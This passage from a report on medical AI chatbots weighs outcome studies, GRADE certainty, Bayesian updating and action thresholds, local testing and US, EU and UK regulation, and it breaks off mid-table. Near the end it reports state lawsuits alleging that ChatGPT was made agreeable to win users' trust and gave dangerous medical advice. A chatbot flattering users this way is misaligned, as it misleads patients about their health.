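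Reviews sometimes fail to separate bad answers from harm to patients, but *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* clearly distinguishes the two. It describes a study in which evaluators judged only 31% of 94 ChatGPT answers correct, and notes that the researchers did not measure how often anyone was misdiagnosed or treated late.

### What studies of real patients measured in 2026

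More studies now involve people who are ill, but few measure health outcomes. Sivanathan and colleagues cite a count of 4,609 studies of LLMs in medicine, of which 19 were randomised trials with real-world data.

In October, *The Lancet* published the trial Reiter described, in which Google's AMIE interviewed patients before their appointments. Google announced it in *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships* (Schaekermann, 2026). *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (Live Well News, 2026) reports that the supervising physicians corrected or added to as many as six chats, while Reiter's account had three. The study had no comparison group. Clinic staff had already ruled out emergencies, as Sivanathan and colleagues point out, so the study could hardly have shown whether AMIE misses them.

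Another Google team ran a randomised study, *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), comparing two kinds of chatbot among 802 American adults with an upcoming medical appointment. One chatbot followed a structured plan and the other had minimal instructions. Among those who answered a survey, 73.8% of people using the structured version felt prepared for their visit, compared with 57.0% of those using the other. Because both groups had a chatbot, the study can't show whether using a chatbot is better than not using one.

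Clinicians also rated the conversations, but their ratings did not correlate significantly with how patients felt. At least one of these surrogates must therefore be a poor guide to how well a visit goes, and the study did not measure health outcomes that could show which one.

In *Effects of a Personalized Retrieval-Augmented Generation Chatbot on Information Needs*, Hwang and Lee (2026) gave some of 45 dialysis patients in South Korea a chatbot that used the patients' own clinical data. After four weeks, these patients had fewer unmet needs for information about medicines and diet than patients given a general version. The difference from standard care was not significant, but with 14 people left in each group, only a very large difference would have been.

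Mental health is further ahead, partly because researchers can measure symptoms with a questionnaire instead of waiting for a rare event. In a trial by Heinz and colleagues, adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of eating disorders were given a generative chatbot, and their symptoms improved more than those of people on a waiting list (Xi, 2026, *Artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot reduced depression, anxiety, and eating disorder risk symptoms*). But giving new and expectant mothers access to a chatbot did not reduce anxiety or depression over a year (Yesil Science, 2026, *AI Chatbots Fail to Lower Maternal Mental Distress*). *AI health chatbot shows no benefit for perinatal anxiety or depression* (Shroff, 2026) also reports this null result.

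These findings don't necessarily conflict. The chatbots and patients differed, and people on a waiting list know they aren't being treated, which can make almost any treatment look effective. The findings show that one chatbot's effect on symptoms doesn't predict another's.

The evidence is thinnest for triage, the use that worries doctors most. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a systematic review, found only four studies, all of older tools that follow fixed rules. The largest recruited 4,456 people but could assess safety for just 126. A new study by Apple and the clinical AI company OpenEvidence may not fill this gap. Its subjects include consumer trust and the quality of answers, according to Pifer Parduhn (2026) in *Apple, OpenEvidence launch conversational health AI study and app*.

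### What "no outcome data" means now

Nobody has shown whether people who ask consumer chatbots about physical symptoms end up healthier or sicker than people who don't. Without that evidence, high test scores don't prove that a chatbot is safe, and critics can't calculate the number of injured patients from an audit's error rate. The Oxford results suggest that such a calculation could even give too low a number, since people can make the wrong decision after getting a good answer.

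Errors found in an audit deserve more weight when few safeguards could stop the answer from causing injury. A parent who gives a baby water on a chatbot's advice may do serious harm within hours, before any doctor hears about it. Someone who gets a poor answer about vitamin D will usually have months to find a better one. The asthma answers from ChatGPT Health came from a single invented patient, but they are worrying because if a real patient in that condition believed the advice, there might be little time for anyone to correct it.

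Some outcome data now exist for clinicians' tools. AI Consult has been tested in a large trial, and a clinic much like Penda's can reasonably expect that it won't cause a big rise in treatment failures over two weeks. That result may not hold for a hospital, a tool that drafts notes or another company's alerts. For most such tools, the only evidence is still graded records, and the Nigerian study suggests that a clinic should check those grades against the judgement of someone who has examined the patient.

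## How should clinicians weigh and act on a new finding?

A clinician who reads that a chatbot mishandled 20% of urgent cases has to decide how far to believe the figure and, separately, whether to act on it. An easy precaution can be worth taking even if the finding is doubtful, and giving up a useful tool may not be justified even if the finding is well supported.

### How GRADE rates certainty

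Guideline panels and systematic reviewers use GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation), the standard system for rating the certainty of medical evidence. *Core GRADE 1* (Guyatt, Agoritsas and colleagues, 2025) introduces a version reduced to its essentials.

The system has four levels of certainty: high, moderate, low and very low. Randomised trials of a treatment start at high, and non-randomised studies start at low because the people who got the treatment may differ from those who didn't in ways that statistical adjustment can't remove. Raters then lower the level for any of five reasons.

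Suppose a team sends 60 vignettes to one chatbot, once each, and three physicians judge 12 of the answers unsafe.

| Reason for lowering the rating | What it means | How it applies to this audit |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of bias | The methods may have pushed the result away from the truth | The graders may have known which chatbot they were grading, or the instructions may have made bad answers more likely |
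| Inconsistency | Studies of the same question disagree, and nobody can explain why | There is nothing to compare it with yet, and audits of similar chatbots report very different rates |
| Indirectness | The evidence doesn't match the clinician's question | The team tested written cases on an older version and measured answers, not injuries |
| Imprecision | There are too few data to pin down the result | 12 in 60 is compatible with a true rate of about 12% to 32%, even if the cases are independent |
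| Publication bias | Some results never come out because of what they show | Other teams may have found no problem and published nothing |

How far to lower the rating depends on what the clinician wants to know. The audit provides very low certainty evidence about whether people who use the chatbot end up worse off than people who don't, because it has no comparison group. *Core GRADE 4* (Guyatt, Wang and colleagues, 2025) almost always rates such studies as very low certainty. But the audit is direct evidence of whether this version gives unsafe answers to messages like these, and may be quite convincing. GRADE was designed for questions about treatments, but the five reasons are still a useful checklist for this narrower question.

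Whether a result is too imprecise also depends on the question. *Core GRADE 2* (Guyatt, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) discusses imprecision together with choosing the target, the claim whose certainty the raters are judging. Twelve unsafe answers are enough to show that the chatbot sometimes gives unsafe advice, but too few to show that it does so more than a quarter of the time.

A comparison group matters less for harms that almost never happen without the treatment. Guyatt, Wang and colleagues describe a study of more than 97,000 outpatient colonoscopies that found 0.85 perforations per 1,000. It needed no comparison group because bowels rarely perforate on their own in any given month. Bromide poisoning is also rare without chatbot advice, but people with heart attacks often delay going to hospital even when they haven't used a chatbot, so a count of delays among chatbot users would need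 a comparison group.

A possible bias that would have worked against a finding is not a reason to lower its rating. If anything, it makes the finding stronger. In the vitamin D study by Shi and colleagues, the instruction to mention urgent care probably made the answers safer, so it is no reason to doubt that some were unsafe.

### Indirectness is usually the biggest problem

Guyatt, Iorio and colleagues (2025), in *Core GRADE 5*, define indirectness as a mismatch between the question and the best available evidence. Their main concern is surrogate outcomes, which can lower a rating by two levels instead of one. For patients with kidney failure, they would lower the rating two levels if a study measured blood calcium and phosphate when the question was about fractures. They might lower it only one level for bone density, which predicts fractures better. By the same logic, clinicians should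 probably lower the rating two levels for a study that measured a chatbot's exam score, and only one for a study that measured the decisions of volunteers who used the chatbot.

A mismatch can also arise when a product changes after the study. In 2020 and 2021, trials showed that certain antibody drugs reduced deaths from COVID-19, and the World Health Organization recommended them. The virus then mutated, and laboratory tests showed that the drugs no longer neutralised it well. Nobody had run new trials, but the guideline panel concluded that the old ones were now very indirect evidence and strongly recommended against the drugs. Similarly, rerunning old test cases on a new version of a chatbot wouldn't show what happens to patients, but it could show that the old finding no longer applies.

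Indirectness and inconsistency are easily confused. If some audits used the app and others the API, a reader can compare their results. If every audit used vignettes, comparing them cannot show how real patients would have fared, so the reader has to reason about likely differences, which Guyatt and colleagues consider less secure.

To judge whether a result applies, clinicians can write down what would have to be true for it to apply. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (2026) attributes much of the gap between tests and real use to unstated assumptions. For the audit of 60 vignettes, a clinician might list the assumptions that patients mention their worst symptom, use the version that was tested and follow the advice. Clinicians will probably doubt at least one of these.

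Evidence from randomised trials can lose levels of certainty too. The Kenyan trial of AI Consult starts at high certainty, but the interval around its estimate runs from a large reduction in treatment failures to a small increase. That imprecision probably lowers the certainty to moderate for a clinic like Penda's. A hospital that uses another model should lower the rating again for indirectness.

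A finding with a low rating may still be true. Guyatt, Iorio and colleagues write that using even very low certainty evidence is preferable to deciding with none.

### Who gains from a striking result

Publication bias has at least three causes, according to Guyatt, Wang and colleagues. Researchers don't submit results they expect journals to find dull, editors and reviewers reject dull results, and companies have an interest in hiding results that could hurt sales.

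For drugs, these causes all tend to make the product look better. Of 74 antidepressant trials registered with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the agency judged 38 positive, and journals published 37 of those. It judged the other 36 negative or questionable. Companies and researchers left 22 of these unpublished and published 11 as if they were positive, so a doctor who read only journals would have seen 48 trials that appeared positive and three that did not.

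With chatbots, the causes can work in opposite directions. For an academic team, a finding that the chatbot did fine is the dull result. If ChatGPT Health had told every emergency patient to go to hospital, the paper would probably have got far less coverage and might have been harder to publish. Independent audits may therefore overstate failure rates. But there seems to be no study of how many reassuring audits go unpublished, so the size of this effect is unknown.

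Companies have the opposite incentive. They can run many internal tests and announce the ones that went well, and choose what to compare their product with. Guyatt, Iorio and colleagues cite an analysis of 49 trials in multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. Seven began enrolling patients into a control group after an earlier trial had shown that another treatment was better than the one the group would receive, and drug companies were the main funders of all seven. A chatbot company could similarly compare its product with a weak rival, or with doctors working in an unfamiliar format.

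Medical AI has a poor record of disclosure. *Public Disclosure of Results From Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Research in Health Care* reports that over 80% of the completed studies in its sample still had undisclosed results after three years. The missing results weren't necessarily bad, since researchers also abandon papers when they run out of time or money. But *Artificial intelligence in neurovascular surgery* describes a search that found only a handful of studies with negative or null results, an implausibly small number for a technology that often fails in new settings.

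Guyatt and colleagues suggest considering rating the evidence lower when all the studies are small and industry paid for most or all of them. For a single finding, it helps to ask whether the same people would have published the opposite result. The answer is more likely to be yes for a preregistered study than for a product announcement.

### How much one study should change a belief

Bayes' rule is a way to calculate how much a new result should change a belief. The calculation uses odds, where a 50% probability is 1 to 1. The reader multiplies the odds that the problem is real before the study by the likelihood ratio to get the odds after it. The likelihood ratio is the chance of seeing this result if the problem is real divided by the chance of seeing it if the problem is not real.

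Suppose a study reports that a chatbot often tells people with emergencies to wait. Assume that a sound study would get this result 80% of the time if the chatbot has the problem and 8% of the time if it doesn't. If this study is sound, the likelihood ratio is 10, so even odds that the chatbot has the problem become 10 to 1, a probability of 91%.

Now suppose there is an even chance that the result is an artefact of the test, perhaps because the chatbot had to answer with a single letter. Such a test would produce the alarming result 60% of the time whether or not the problem is real. The two chances are then:

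- if the problem is real, 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.70
- if it is not, 0.5 × 0.08 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.34

The likelihood ratio falls to about 2, which raises a 50% probability to only 67%. Most of that fall comes from the false-positive rate of 0.34, because a flawed test often flags a safe chatbot as unsafe.

| Probability before the study | After a sound study | After a study that may be an artefact |
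|---|---|---|
| 10% | 53% | 19% |
| 50% | 91% | 67% |
| 80% | 98% | 89% |

If someone later shows that the format made no difference, the probability should rise from 67% to 91%. If the format turns out to explain the result, the probability should return to 50%, not fall to zero, because a flawed test can't show that a chatbot is safe.

A second study adds less if it could have the same flaw as the first. Two doubtful studies with unrelated flaws would multiply the odds by about 4. If both used the same format, so that either both results are artefacts or neither is, the factor is only 2.7. Adding a sound study with a different design would raise the factor to about 20.

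Selective publication can weaken the evidence from even sound research. Suppose ten teams each run a sound study of a safe chatbot, and the public hears only about alarming results. There is a 57% chance that at least one team gets such a result by bad luck. If the chatbot were dangerous, at least one alarming result would be almost certain. Someone who hears that a study found a serious problem, and doesn't know about the other nine, should therefore multiply the odds that the chatbot is dangerous by about 1.8 instead of 10.

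All these inputs are guesses, and two sensible clinicians could disagree about them. The calculation is most useful for finding out which guess matters. Here it is the chance that the finding is an artefact, so a clinician with an hour to spare should spend it reading the methods and the exact prompts.

### When to act on a doubtful finding

*Rational decision making in medicine* describes a threshold as the link between evidence, which comes in degrees, and decisions, which are often yes or no. Pauker and Kassirer introduced the idea to medicine in 1975 and extended it to decisions about testing in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980).

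Let *p* be the probability that the problem is real, *B* the benefit of acting if it is, and *C* the cost of acting if it isn't. Acting is worthwhile on average when *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*. Rearranging this gives the rule:

act when *p* > *C* / (*C* + *B*)

Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, write the same threshold as 1/(1 + *B*/*H*), where *H* is the harm of treating someone who doesn't have the disease. Doctors already reason this way without calculating it. According to *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine*, they may treat malaria even when it isn't very likely, because it can kill quickly, but want to be nearly certain of cancer before starting chemotherapy.

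A clinician worried about chatbots can easily ask patients whether they use them and warn them not to let a chatbot rule out an emergency. Suppose this does 1 unit of harm, in lost time and annoyance, if the worry is groundless and brings 19 units of benefit if it is real. The warning is then worth giving if the chance that the worry is real is above 1/20, or 5%. A clinician who thought the problem only 10% likely before reading any study should already have been giving the warning.

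If withdrawing a useful tool would do 30 units of harm when the finding is false and 10 units of good when it is true, withdrawal is justified only if the finding is more than 75% likely to be true. The sound study, at 91%, meets that threshold, but the doubtful one, at 67%, does not. If the tool's mistakes could kill someone within hours, withdrawing it might do 70 units of good. The threshold would then be 30%, and even the doubtful study would justify withdrawal.

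A clinic also has options between keeping a tool and withdrawing it. It could switch off the tool's triage advice and keep its note-taking, or it could get more evidence. Pauker and Kassirer worked out two thresholds for cases where a doctor can order another test. The doctor does nothing if the probability of disease is below the lower threshold, treats if it is above the upper one, and tests if it is in between. A clinic that is 67% sure of a problem but needs to be 75% sure before it withdraws the tool is a good candidate for a quick local test.

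Djulbegovic and colleagues note that doctors haven't used the rule widely, partly because its thresholds have seemed implausibly far from those seen in practice. People also value outcomes differently, so the researchers add a weight for how much the patient minds the harm of treatment compared with the harm of the disease. With medical AI, the clinic often pays for a tool's withdrawal while patients suffer from its mistakes, so a clinic that counts only its own costs will set the threshold too high.

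### What professional bodies advised

Advice to patients in 2026 was cautious, and some of it relied on very little evidence. In a March sheet, the American Medical Association (AMA) wrote, "If you are sick or hurt, don't rely on AI." In May, an AMA infographic told people not to rely on AI for emergencies, diagnosis or treatment decisions, and to call 911 or seek immediate care for "serious or sudden symptoms". The AMA's announcement of the infographic refers to "best practices" but cites no study.

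The announcement also suggests five prompts, one of which asks for the common causes of a set of symptoms, how they differ and what details would narrow them down. This prompt is sensible, but it comes very close to asking for a diagnosis, and many patients will not notice the difference.

Advice not to use chatbots in an emergency also works only if people know they are in one. The man with the tight chest asks a chatbot because he thinks he has indigestion. The asthma patient from the ChatGPT Health test had been wheezing for 12 hours, so the word "sudden" might not seem to fit. Clinicians would probably do better to tell patients that a chatbot's reassurance is no reason to wait if a symptom is severe or getting worse.

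In February, the San Francisco physician Ranji went further and advised patients not to use public LLMs for diagnosis or triage for now, citing the Oxford volunteer study and the ChatGPT Health test. Lin relied on the same two studies in his post for family doctors but accepted low-stakes uses such as translating jargon, summarising test results and preparing for a visit.

The two studies support a warning more than a ban. In the Oxford study, people with a chatbot chose the right action about as often as people who mostly used web searches. That gives no reason to rely on a chatbot for triage, but it also doesn't show that people would be safer without one. Lin adds that ChatGPT Health's advice was too urgent in 65% of non-urgent cases, so following it could also lead to unnecessary appointments.

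ECRI, which ranked chatbot misuse as the top technology hazard of 2026, advised users to verify a chatbot's answers with a knowledgeable source. ECRI's *AI Resources* also lists "Navigating the AI Diagnostic Dilemma" as its top patient safety concern for the year. Blum reports in *Misuse of AI chatbots in health care* that the hazard list draws on surveys of ECRI's members, literature reviews, device tests and incident investigations. In GRADE terms, most of this is indirect evidence combined with expert judgement. It is enough to support low-burden advice, such as checking an answer with a pharmacist, although someone in pain in the middle of the night may have nobody to ask.

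epocrates' *Millions of Americans now turn to AI for health advice* (2026) suggests that doctors ask patients whether they used AI before or after a visit, and be ready to correct what it told them. TechTarget reports that an article in *The Laryngoscope* similarly recommends starting with empathy when a patient brings in a chatbot's opinion, then making the decision with the patient. This makes sense because patients who expect to be scolded may not mention the chatbot next time.

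There appears to be no trial of whether asking or warning patients changes what they do. Asking also takes time, since half a minute with each of 20 patients adds up to ten minutes a day. The evidence for asking isn't strong, but such a small step needs little evidence to justify it.

### How a health service can test a tool for itself

A clinic that wants to use an AI tool can also collect its own evidence. The Joint Commission, the main accreditor of US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI published guidance on this in 2025. According to *New Guidance on Responsible Use of AI* (Palmieri, Robertson and Cohen, 2026), it mainly calls for a committee to oversee AI, tests on local patient data before use, and continuous monitoring afterwards.

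| Stage | What the health service does | When to stop or go back |
|---|---|---|
| Silent test | Runs the tool on live cases without showing staff the output | Serious errors exceed a limit set in advance |
| Limited use | Lets a few clinicians use it, with a person approving each output | An error harms a patient, or staff approve bad advice |
| Wider use | Grades a random sample of cases every month | The number of errors passes the limit |
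| Update | Reruns saved cases on the new version | The new version does worse |

Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) describes silent trials as a low-risk way to test a tool, because clinicians don't see the tool's results during treatment. These trials matter because a tool that works in one hospital may fail in another. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes one in Britain's National Health Service. The X-ray tool ran while radiologists worked as usual without seeing its output, and the study team later reviewed the results to choose the tool's settings.

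*A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* covers 75 studies. Most reported technical measures of accuracy, but far fewer checked the tool's output against what was actually wrong with the patient. That check is especially important for LLMs, because plans in the Nigerian study could look better on paper without matching the patient any better. There are no formal guidelines for silent trials, although the team at Adelaide is working on some.

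A silent test also can't show how staff will react to a tool, because they don't see its output. Kenyan clinicians fully followed only about a fifth of AI Consult's red alerts, and a silent test could not have revealed that. Silent tests don't suit chatbots for patients either, because what a patient types next depends on the last reply. A clinic could start with supervised chats instead, as the researchers did in Google's AMIE trial.

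During limited use, the clinic should be able to return to its old procedure at once. *Agentic AI workflows in anatomic pathology* recommends a pilot with explicit human approval, limited privileges and a tested fallback. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) also recommends setting stopping criteria before the rollout begins. If staff set them later, they may find reasons to keep a tool they have come to like.

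A clinic can use a simple stopping rule. For example, it might tolerate potentially harmful advice in 2% of visits. This is a strict limit, since reviewers found such advice in about 8% of records with an early version of Penda's tool. Each month, reviewers grade 200 randomly chosen records, and the clinic pauses the tool if nine or more contain potentially harmful advice. If the true rate is 2%, this rule will cause a needless pause about once every four years. If the rate rises to 6%, the clinic has an 85% chance of pausing the tool in the first month.

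This rule is unlikely to catch rare but serious errors. An error that occurs in one visit in 5,000 has only a 4% chance of appearing in a month's sample. The clinic therefore also needs an easy way for staff to report problems, and a single serious injury that the tool may have contributed to should be enough to trigger a review.

Health services have little guidance on choosing such limits. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a review of reviews, finds that researchers widely recommend monitoring but rarely specify which measures to use, how often to check them or what result should lead to action. It cites an analysis in which 84% of frameworks for introducing AI covered planning but only 24% covered improvement after deployment. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* similarly finds little direct evidence on how organisations monitor, change and retire their tools. The sequence in the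 table is reasonable practice, but nobody has shown that it prevents injuries.

Updates need particular care because a vendor can change a tool overnight. *Agentic AI workflows in anatomic pathology* recommends considering a new validation after any change to the model, prompts, knowledge sources or permissions. A clinic can make this easier by saving a few hundred of its own cases, with the correct answers, and testing every new version on them. It should also get the vendor to promise notice of changes so that it knows when to retest.

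*Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) splits the monitoring of a tool in use between developers and health services. Developers track whether the system is stable and its behaviour drifts, and health services check whether it is safe in their own work. Ideally, monitoring would also cover patients' health, but the data are often spread across separate organisations.

This is a lot of work for a small hospital, and Palmieri and colleagues note that nearly two-thirds of US hospitals have fewer than 100 beds. They cite a survey in which 61% of hospitals using AI or other predictive models had tested accuracy on local data, and 44% had checked for bias. They also question whether thousands of hospitals should each repeat the same evaluation, since hospitals rely on state licensing agencies instead of re-examining every doctor themselves.

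Small hospitals could share test cases and results, and do their own checks for what differs locally. They could also combine evidence across tools. *Large language models require a new form of oversight* (2025) proposes monitoring LLMs by capability. If the same model is used in separate tools that write discharge summaries, visit notes and patient instructions, each tool may show only a few errors, but the combined errors might reveal a general weakness in summarising.

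A certificate can't replace this testing. Digital Health Insights' *Hackensack Meridian earns first Joint Commission AI certification* (2026) reports that the Joint Commission launched a voluntary AI certification in June 2026 and that a New Jersey health system was the first to earn it. But Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations* explains that the programme assesses how an organisation manages AI and does not certify individual products.

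### Caution has victims too

Some people who turn to a chatbot have no good alternative. Patient Care Online (2026) cites a KFF poll in which about one in five people who had used AI for health information said they couldn't get an appointment or had no usual provider. A similar share cited the cost of care. According to the article, Robert Shpiner, a doctor at the University of California, Los Angeles, argues that warnings about inaccuracy are correct but don't address why people want these tools.

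The psychiatrist Thomas Kim makes a similar point about mental health in the Texas Medical Association's *Use of AI Chatbots Grows in Mental Health Care; Physicians Can Help*, blaming cost, distance and waiting lists. But he told Texas Medicine that chatbots are more likely than not "an easier wrong" in health care.

This is a strong objection to telling everyone to stop. If a patient would otherwise search the web or do nothing, the right comparison is with those options, not with a good doctor. A chatbot that wrongly reassures some people may still send more people to hospital than it keeps at home. In the threshold rule, the lost benefit is part of *C*. If the benefit of stopping a dangerous habit is 10 units, the threshold is 50% for a patient with a regular doctor who would lose 10 units by stopping needlessly, and 80% for a patient with no doctor who would lose 40.

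But people without a doctor have nobody to correct a chatbot's mistake, so *B* may be larger for them too. Better access to advice helps only if the advice is good enough, and nobody has measured whether it is for physical symptoms. The KFF poll suggests that lack of access is not the main reason people use chatbots, since larger shares wanted quick answers, information before a visit or privacy.

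The objection is much weaker against a narrow warning. Someone who learns not to let a chatbot rule out an emergency can still use it to understand a test result or prepare for an appointment. But some people will go to an emergency department unnecessarily because of the warning, and they may get a large bill. Clinicians can reduce these visits by giving patients the number of a nurse line or an out-of-hours service along with the warning.

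## What can regulators do before the evidence is mature?

A clinic that doubts a chatbot can warn its own patients, but a regulator's decisions apply to everyone, and the regulator needs legal authority over the product before it can order anything. For medical AI, that authority usually depends on what the company says the product is for, which doesn't reliably indicate how dangerous the product's answers are.

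### When US law treats software as a medical device

Under US law, software is a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease, unless Congress has excluded that kind of software. Congress excluded several kinds in 2016, and the FDA revised its interpretation of two of those exclusions in January 2026.

One exclusion covers tools for clinicians that meet four conditions, according to the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). The tool must not analyse medical images or signals such as a heart tracing. It must work from ordinary medical information such as symptoms and test results. It must support a health professional's decision without replacing their judgement, and the professional must be able to check the basis for each recommendation. The FDA thinks this last condition fails when a decision is urgent, because the professional doesn't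 have time to check.

The other exclusion covers software that encourages a healthy lifestyle. In *General Wellness* (2026), the FDA also says it does not intend to enforce device rules for low-risk wellness products that mention some chronic diseases, such as an app that promotes exercise to reduce the risk of high blood pressure. Makers of these products don't have to report injuries to the FDA as device makers do. The FDA warns that being covered by this policy does not mean a product has been shown to be safe or effective.

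| Software | Position under the FDA's 2026 guidance |
|---|---|
| Tracks sleep and suggests better habits | Not a device |
| Gives a doctor a list of treatment options and the reasons for them | Not a device if it meets all four conditions |
| Estimates a patient's long-term risk of heart disease for a doctor | The FDA does not intend to enforce device rules |
| Predicts a heart attack or similar event in the next 24 hours | Device |
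| Calculates an insulin dose for a patient | Device |

A tool like Kenya's AI Consult could have some functions that count as a medical device and others that don't. Its routine suggestions might meet the four conditions, but the FDA classes software as a device if it alerts staff to a life-threatening condition such as sepsis.

The FDA has authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, but none that uses generative AI, according to a September report by MedTech Dive. On 18 August the agency published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. According to its web page, the paper is not guidance, proposes no change in policy, and leaves open whether the FDA would need new legal powers. Reuter (2026), in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*, reports that the agency received hundreds of comments.

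Rules may be years away, judging by the FDA's record on AI devices. The agency published a discussion paper in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, and the main guidance came years after that, according to the law firm Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

### How "not for diagnosis" keeps a chatbot outside the rules

Suppose two companies build chatbots on the same model. The first advertises its chatbot as a way to find out whether chest pain is a heart attack. The second says its chatbot helps people understand their health and is "not for diagnosis". A man with chest pain would get the same reply from either chatbot, but only the first company has clearly stated a medical purpose.

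In US law, a disclaimer alone does not determine whether a product is a medical device. FDA regulations let the agency infer intended use from a product's design and the circumstances in which a company offers it, as well as from the company's claims. Under the guidance on decision support, software that gives patients recommendations about disease meets the definition of a device. A chatbot that names diseases and tells people to seek urgent care would not fit the wellness policy, which depends on what a product does as well as how its maker describes it.

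On a plain reading, the FDA could probably argue that a product like ChatGPT Health is a device. It does not appear to have done so publicly, and MedTech Dive reports that commercial chatbots are currently outside its purview. Covington points out that the August paper does not explain which generative AI functions count as devices. According to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), the FDA lists unclear boundaries of intended use among the technology's risks.

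It is reasonable for regulators to look at a product's purpose, because people also look up chest pain in search engines and library books, and a rule that covered everything people consult about their health would be unworkable. But the current boundary rewards companies for disclaiming a medical use instead of testing it. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer who advises on device rules, told MedTech Dive that most generative AI tools are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space".

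### Europe and Britain

The EU's Medical Device Regulation also relies on intended purpose, which it takes from the maker's label, instructions and promotional material. Most software that informs diagnosis or treatment needs an outside body to check its evidence before sale. If a wrong decision could cause death, the software goes into the highest risk class.

The EU's AI Act adds duties for devices that need an outside check, such as keeping records and allowing human oversight. It also classes AI systems intended to triage emergency patients as high-risk. The Act as passed applies the device duties from August 2027, but the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to delay them by up to a year.

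One part of the Act applies to general chatbots regardless of their stated purpose. Companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models must track serious incidents, which can include serious harm to a person's health, and report them to the Commission's AI Office. The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties in August 2026. This may be the EU's best legal means of getting information about harm from a product like ChatGPT, though it won't help much if companies don't learn what happened to their users.

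Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) wrote in 2023 that an LLM meant only for general purposes was unlikely to count as a medical device, but that one a company had adapted or marketed for medical use probably would. Much medical software in Great Britain is still in the lowest risk class, where makers certify their own products. In the MHRA's AI Airlock programme, companies try out products under supervision and the regulator learns what evidence to ask for. In September 2025, the MHRA also announced a national commission to advise on new rules for AI in healthcare.

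OpenAI left Britain, Switzerland and the European Economic Area out of the first launch of ChatGPT Health, but people there could still ask ordinary ChatGPT the same questions and get health advice.

### US states regulate what companies claim

Several US states have acted without waiting for the FDA, mostly on mental health and on chatbots that pose as professionals. California's AB 489, in force since January 2026, bars companies from suggesting that an AI system's advice comes from a licensed clinician. Illinois banned AI therapy in 2025, with fines of up to $10,000 per violation. Utah requires mental health chatbots to disclose that they are AI and gives companies a legal defence if they document safeguards such as testing before release.

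Legislators needed little research to justify the California rule, because pretending to be a nurse is deceptive even if the advice is good. But none of these laws would stop a chatbot that identifies itself as AI from telling the man with chest pain to wait two days. Some of the laws may not last, since the president ordered the Justice Department in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws in court.

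States can also use their ordinary consumer protection laws. On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their own state courts. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports their claim that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable to win users' trust and then abused that trust, partly by giving dangerous medical advice. Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026) says they also accuse the company of presenting ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. OpenAI replied that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with states on industry-wide rules.

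These suits don't depend on whether ChatGPT is a medical device. The states mainly have to show that OpenAI misled people or treated them unfairly, and a "not for diagnosis" notice may not help OpenAI much if the rest of its marketing suggested otherwise. The financial stakes can be large. Levy (2026) notes in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* that Meta had agreed to an $18 billion settlement over children's safety before the states filed.

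The allegations are unproven. A lawsuit is a slow way to get a fault fixed, but it can produce evidence that researchers can't get. If a case survives the early stages, the states can demand internal safety tests and user complaints. A coalition of 42 states had already subpoenaed OpenAI in June for records, including some about how it handles health data, according to eWeek's *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*. But courts often keep such documents secret, so the public may not see them for years.

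Courts may scrutinize published audits more closely than the news media did. Many US courts follow the Supreme Court's 1993 *Daubert* decision, under which judges consider whether an expert's method has a known error rate and has been peer reviewed. Neither is required, so a judge could admit a preprint, but OpenAI's lawyers would ask whether anyone had replicated its findings.

### How an unreviewed figure becomes a policy argument

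A preprint faces no such questioning when an opinion article cites it as evidence, so its results can be overgeneralized. The December 2026 commentary by Klaus and MacCarthy, for example, treats NOHARM's results as rates for chatbots' advice in general.

Klaus and MacCarthy argue that the findings are even more alarming for the general public, and mention that over 40 million people a day ask ChatGPT about health. A legislator's assistant could easily multiply that number by GPT-5.5's rate of 8.9% and get more than 3.5 million dangerous answers a day, though Klaus and MacCarthy don't do this. NOHARM cannot support that estimate because its cases came from doctors who needed a specialist's help.

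Klaus and MacCarthy also write that the study examined real interactions between physicians and LLMs, but the harm rates were based on real questions that doctors had originally sent to human specialists.

Tools built for clinicians may offer a way forward. They had potential for severe harm in only 2.9% to 5.4% of cases, which is promising for doctors. But the same tools could do much worse if companies opened them to the public, who would ask different questions and might leave out the important symptom.

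The commentary omits a comparison that could change the policy, which is that NOHARM's hypothetical system that recommended nothing did worse than every real model. Most patients could also see a doctor, so this result doesn't mean they are better off with a chatbot. But anyone who cites the 8.9% figure as a reason to remove access to chatbots needs to explain what people would use instead.

The preprint is good evidence that widely used models make serious omissions on hard cases. A legislator can responsibly use it to justify independent testing, but not to estimate how many people chatbots injure.

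### What each measure costs and what it would reveal

Regulators have many options besides banning a chatbot and leaving it alone. The table compares seven.

| Measure | Cost | How easily regulators can undo it | Evidence it produces | Evidence needed first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling | Very low | Easily | Almost none | A plausible risk |
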